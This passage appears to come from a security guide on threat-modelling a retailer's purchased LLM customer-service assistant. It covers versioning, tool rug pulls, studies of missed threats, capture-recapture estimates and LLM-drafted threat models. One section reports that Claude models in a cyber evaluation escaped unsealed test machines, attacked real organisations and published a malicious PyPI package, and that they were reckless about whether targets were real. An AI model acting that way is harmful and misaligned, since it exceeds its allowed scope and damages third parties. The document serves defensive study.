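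A model's name doesn't reliably show which release is running either. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months. All nine of the model developers they examined offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety report. The retailer should ask its vendor to use a fixed model version and name it in writing. That would make A5 more likely to hold, although the provider could still change a filter or the settings around the model.

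The team should read both the vendor's and the provider's terms before running many tests, because six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader clauses about competing products.

### Tools that change after approval

A tool's owner can get a harmless tool approved and then make it harmful, which security researchers call a rug pull. According to *ETDI* (2025), programs that use MCP, the common standard for connecting tools, typically don't recheck a tool's full definition each time they call it. *MCP-38* (2026) adds that they don't alert users when a definition changes. The owner can replace the description, redirect requests to another server, or alter the code without changing the description.

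Most changes are probably innocent, but they are common. In the servers sampled for *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and retired another 22.1%. Descriptions in the public MCP registry change less often. Afsar cites an 89-day study of 19,099 servers in which only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes.

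*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) finds that rechecking only the servers that change often misses too many changes elsewhere. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text that the reviewer saw and also checking every server periodically. The vendor could tie approvals to the text by storing a hash, a short code computed from the text, and blocking the tool whenever the code no longer matches.

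A hash of a tool's description won't detect a change in the code behind the tool. *ProbeID* (2026) reports an experiment that repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers. From day 22 onwards, seven tools gave different results than they had on the first day, although every server still reported the same version number. An automatic check based on such requests refused three of the seven. In a simulated rug pull, the check cut the share of calls that returned wrong data from 6.3% to 1.7%. Some bad calls still get through, so the approvals and payment limits outside the model remain necessary.

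### Test environments that were not sealed

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic wrongly assumed that its test environments were offline. Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model breaks into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. During one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

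Written as a register entry, the assumption was "the exercise machines can't reach the internet, therefore models can safely run without their usual safeguards". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the exercises. Neither company knew the machines were online. Trying to open a public web page from one of them would probably have exposed the error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself.

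The discovery came about because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own records. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw, whereas Claude had simply used an open connection. The retailer should likewise look into incidents at other companies, even when their cause couldn't apply to its own system.

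Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Its automated search had missed another set of runs with internet access, where the company found a fourth incident in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. A team that discovers a false assumption should expect its first list of affected cases to be incomplete.

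Anthropic also had to revise its explanation. In July it said the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. By September it considered that claim too strong, because the claim relied on the models' self-reports. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Sealing the machines would have prevented the incidents but wouldn't have corrected this recklessness.

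Retesting also has limits here. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on real systems.

The company now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every exercise, monitor runs live and state which targets are in scope. It also wants prompts to use instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still makes sense if a configuration mistake makes the claim false. For the same reason, the retailer could ask its vendor to write "Do not send email" in the system prompt. An injected instruction might override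 that, so the team would still need to confirm that the console switch disables the email tool.

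## How much threat models miss

The retailer's team would not have known that customers' questions enter the help-centre index if the vendor's engineer hadn't mentioned the Sunday update. Whoever approves the threat model will want to know how many other routes are missing from it. Nobody can count them directly, but researchers have measured how much people overlook in systems where experts had separately identified the threats.

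### What trained students overlooked

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 final-year master's students apply STRIDE to an online news publisher's system. The study ran over three successive years, with the students divided into 14 teams. They had lectures, about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue that breaks each general threat into specific ones. Each team started in a four-hour lab and had about ten days to finish. In the first two years the system had no security controls. In the third, the students added login and access controls before analysing it.

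| | Years 1 and 2 (10 teams) | Year 3 (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that the teams missed | 64% | 69% |

Most of the threats the teams wrote down were right, but they missed about two thirds of those they could have found. The hourly rate for the first two years excludes the time spent writing threats up. Including that time halves the rate to 0.9 per hour.

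Teams varied widely around the averages. One found 53 of 55 applicable threats and another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer didn't find more threats, but teams that rated the search as harder did. Scandariato and colleagues got the impression that most students didn't know how much they had missed. A reviewer therefore learns little from hearing that a team spent three weeks on its model, or that the work went smoothly.

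A team got credit for a kind of threat if it gave one example anywhere in the system, so the 64% doesn't count other places where the team overlooked that kind of threat. It also leaves out any threat missing from the catalogue. On the other hand, it gives trivial and disastrous threats the same weight, and a professional might skip some of the trivial ones on purpose.

In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) tested whether it matters how analysts go through the diagram. They randomly assigned 45 master's students, nearly all working in pairs, to one of two variants. In STRIDE per element, the analyst examines each box, store and arrow by itself, and in STRIDE per interaction, each exchange, such as a command from a home's control unit to a heater. The students had about two hours to analyse a home-monitoring system.

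The pairs working per element found 2.5 correct threats an hour, and 40% of the threats they reported were correct. The pairs working per interaction found 3.57 an hour, and 43% of their reported threats were correct. In the original experiment, with 110 students, the per-element teams were slightly ahead on both measures. The differences were not statistically significant in either experiment, so a team can choose whichever variant it prefers. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, but couldn't establish that they were.

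The students' accuracy in the replication looks much worse than the 81% in the earlier study, but the scoring was stricter. A threat without a description or a stated assumption counted as wrong, and one pair had 63 errors, apparently because they listed categories with nothing beside them. The replication didn't measure missed threats, so it can't confirm or correct the figure of two thirds.

### How far this carries over to LLM systems

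Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on an LLM system, so a report on one shouldn't reuse the percentages. The students were beginners, which probably made their results worse than a security team's would be. But they had complete documentation, while the retailer's team has only a brochure and a console. A team modelling an LLM system would probably show the same pattern of mostly correct threats, many omissions and little awareness of them, because nothing about an LLM would make omissions easier to notice.

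The closest evidence is about threat modelling methods rather than the people who use them. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three published methods made for AI systems to a small company's software, which reads customers' emails and produces market reports with the help of an LLM. They compared the resulting threats with the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. One category, weaknesses in vector indexes, didn't apply to this system.

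| OWASP category (2025) | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain, output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

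All three methods missed the same five of the nine applicable categories. Two of these, excessive agency and supply chain, would be serious omissions for the retailer, because excessive agency includes an assistant that can pay refunds unchecked and supply chain includes the rented model. ThreatFinderAI missed them even though it draws on MITRE ATLAS and another OWASP catalogue.

The study covers one system, and the researchers matched threats to categories by their own judgement. They left out doubtful matches, which may make the methods look worse than they are. But they also credited a method with a whole category for finding a single threat in it, which flatters the results. Seven of the company's developers read the results and still thought the exercise worthwhile. One said of leaks through cloud services that "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

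### Estimating the gap from two lists

A team can get a rough idea of what it has missed by having two people work separately. Suppose two members of the retailer's team each list the assistant's entry points. One finds 12 and the other 10, with 8 in common, so together they have found 14.

Biologists use a simple formula for this problem, called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. If n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of animals in both, the estimated population is

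N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

The second person found 8 of the first person's 12 entry points, or two thirds. If the second person also found two thirds of all the entry points, then the 10 they found are two thirds of the total, and the total is 15. The team found 14 different entry points, so by this estimate it missed one.

The calculation assumes that the two people search independently and that every entry point is equally easy to find. A shared checklist badly violates the second assumption. Suppose the checklist names 8 entry points and both people find all of them, which accounts for the 8 in common. Outside the checklist, one person finds 4 entry points and the other finds 2, with no overlap. If there were 16 unlisted entry points, random searches that found 4 and 2 of them would have no overlap 55% of the time, so the result is consistent with a true total of 24. The team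 would then have missed 10 entry points, while the estimate was that it had missed 1.

Leaving the listed items out of the calculation corrects this. For the unlisted items, the formula divides by zero and so gives no upper limit on what is missing, which is correct when two lists don't overlap. The estimate will instead be too high if one person knows the website and the other knows the database, because their lists will overlap very little.

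With so few items, the result also depends on which ones the team counts as the same. If the team decides that "order notes" and "gift messages" are different entry points, the overlap drops from 8 to 7 and the estimate rises to 17.

Software engineers have tried the same idea on inspections, in which several people read a document for defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several versions of the estimate with the actual number of defects in requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low.

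Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its simplest form takes the total number of items two people found and adds half the number that only one of them found. For the retailer's lists that gives 14 + 6/2 = 17, still well short of 24. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues report that most evaluations recommended the same version, but that there was little experience of using it in practice.

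Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the estimates come out low because real inspections don't meet the assumptions. They propose a correction factor based on experience. Briand and colleagues tried adjusting their estimates by the errors from earlier inspections, but were less hopeful because the approach's theoretical limits showed up in their data.

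An estimate well above the number found is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate close to it is weak reassurance. It is weaker still when a component is closed. Two people who read the same brochure will both miss a feature it omits, however independently they work, so comparing lists would not have revealed the Sunday update.

### Threat models drafted by an LLM

An LLM can produce a long list of threats in minutes, which makes it an obvious candidate for a second reader. ThreMoLIA, a drafting tool proposed by Jedrzejewski and colleagues, retrieves project documents and threat catalogues, builds a prompt from them and checks the resulting draft. Some of the planned checks compare drafts for related inputs. For example, adding a data store to the diagram shouldn't make unrelated threats disappear. The checks produce a "health score" for the user, but Jedrzejewski and colleagues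 acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure a threat model's quality, so it's unclear what a good score would mean.

ThreMoLIA's developers have since tested it on two applications deliberately built with vulnerabilities, 70 in all (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*). Running on GPT-5, ThreMoLIA described threats that covered 65 of them. Microsoft's conventional threat modelling tool covered 39. It missed all ten vulnerabilities in one application's AI customer support, all of which ThreMoLIA covered.

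That is a strong but qualified result on missed threats. The score of 65 combines two configurations of ThreMoLIA on the larger application, a fictional bank with 63 vulnerabilities. With only the diagram, the tool covered 46. Adamov and colleagues didn't count false alarms. GPT-5 may also have seen the applications in training, though the researchers changed the names to reduce that risk. The tool received an accurate diagram of each system, and the retailer can't supply one.

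The bank's known total provides a check on the capture-recapture formula. One configuration covered 54 vulnerabilities, the other 52, and together they covered 58, so they had 48 in common. The formula estimates a total of 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5, which suggests that the two together missed almost nothing, but they missed five. Both configurations used the same model and much of the same material, so they missed some of the same vulnerabilities, which makes running an LLM twice a poor substitute for adding a second person.

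LLMs do less well in comparisons with human threat models. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compares 56 threat models from six LLM-based tools with the work of novices and experts on two biometric login systems. The tools did poorly overall and worst on the threats that experts had found. Software matched the threats by sentence meaning, so it may have missed some that a tool worded differently. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* describes a test of three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats that weren't on the list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' threat models.

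Language models also have difficulty sorting threats. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) covers 52 configurations of eight models. Larger models were generally better at assigning threats to STRIDE categories, but not reliably enough for threat modelling. Extra training on security or telecoms didn't consistently help.

Much of this evidence comes from older models, such as o1, o3 and GPT-5, and current ones may well miss less. Even a better model lacks the details the vendor hasn't disclosed. It may guess at them, and the usual defence against such guesses works badly on a partly known system. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a drafting tool that scans a system's code, rejects any threat that names a component the scan didn't find, and has a human expert flag false alarms. The retailer can't run that scan because it doesn't have the vendor's code. It could check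 threats against its own diagram, but that would also reject correct guesses about parts missing from the diagram. If a draft mentions a queue for failed refunds, the team should ask the vendor whether one exists before deleting the threat.

These evaluations scored threats, so they don't show how often a draft relies on an assumption without stating it. Given the brochure, for example, a model might take "looks up orders" to mean that the tool can't change them, and so list only threats that involve reading orders. Its list wouldn't reveal that assumption, A2(a). The team can ask for the condition behind each threat and each omission, then enter those conditions in the register without evidence, since the model can't provide any.

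Fluent writing makes such gaps harder to spot. A post on Adam Shostack's blog, Shostack + Friends, calls one LLM-written threat model "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". One of its complaints, that the draft starts with assets and attackers instead of the four questions, is debatable because Intel's method also starts with assets. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti offer a more useful test in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*. They want a description to fit the system at hand, explain why the threat matters, and identify the design flaw and a remedy. A threat that would read equally well with another company's name in it fails the first part of this test.

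It makes sense for people to write their own lists before they read the model's. Otherwise the draft becomes a shared checklist, which affects later estimates as described above.

### Signs of a weak threat model

A reviewer rarely has time to repeat the analysis, but can look for evidence that the team did it carefully.

A diagram with no unknowns marked is suspicious if the system includes a closed component. The reviewer can ask of any arrow on the supplier's side who has seen that connection, and when. If the only evidence is the supplier's brochure, the arrow should be marked "stated", and the reviewer should ask about several more arrows.

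Some threat models list no excluded threats. Every team leaves some out, and in the study of 640 assumptions, most served to exclude threats, so an empty list usually means that nobody wrote the exclusions down. The reviewer can pick a threat from a published catalogue that is missing from the model, such as poisoned memory, and ask why it isn't there and what would make the team add it. A good answer names a condition that someone could check. If the team answers "We didn't think it was relevant", it has either made an assumption it can't state or never considered the threat.

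If every confidence level is high, the team may have excellent access to the system, as it might for software it wrote itself. For a bought product, people more likely rated how sure they felt. In that case, the reviewer should ask, "What would you have had to find to write 'low'?" and request the evidence for the entry used to rule out the most harmful threat. The reviewer should also recheck any two entries that cite the same salesperson and any entry whose evidence is older than the product's latest release.

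The last sign is that, after a year, at least one entry in the register should have turned out to be false. If a team has checked 15 independent assumptions, each with a 0.8 probability of being true, it should expect about three to be false, and the chance that none are is only 3.5%. A record with no false entries therefore suggests that the team's estimates were too cautious, that its checks couldn't have failed, or that it never made them. The reviewer should ask, "Which check came closest to changing your mind, and what result would have done so?" The retailer's team could answer by showing its entry for A3, marked false, and the threats the team reopened as a result.
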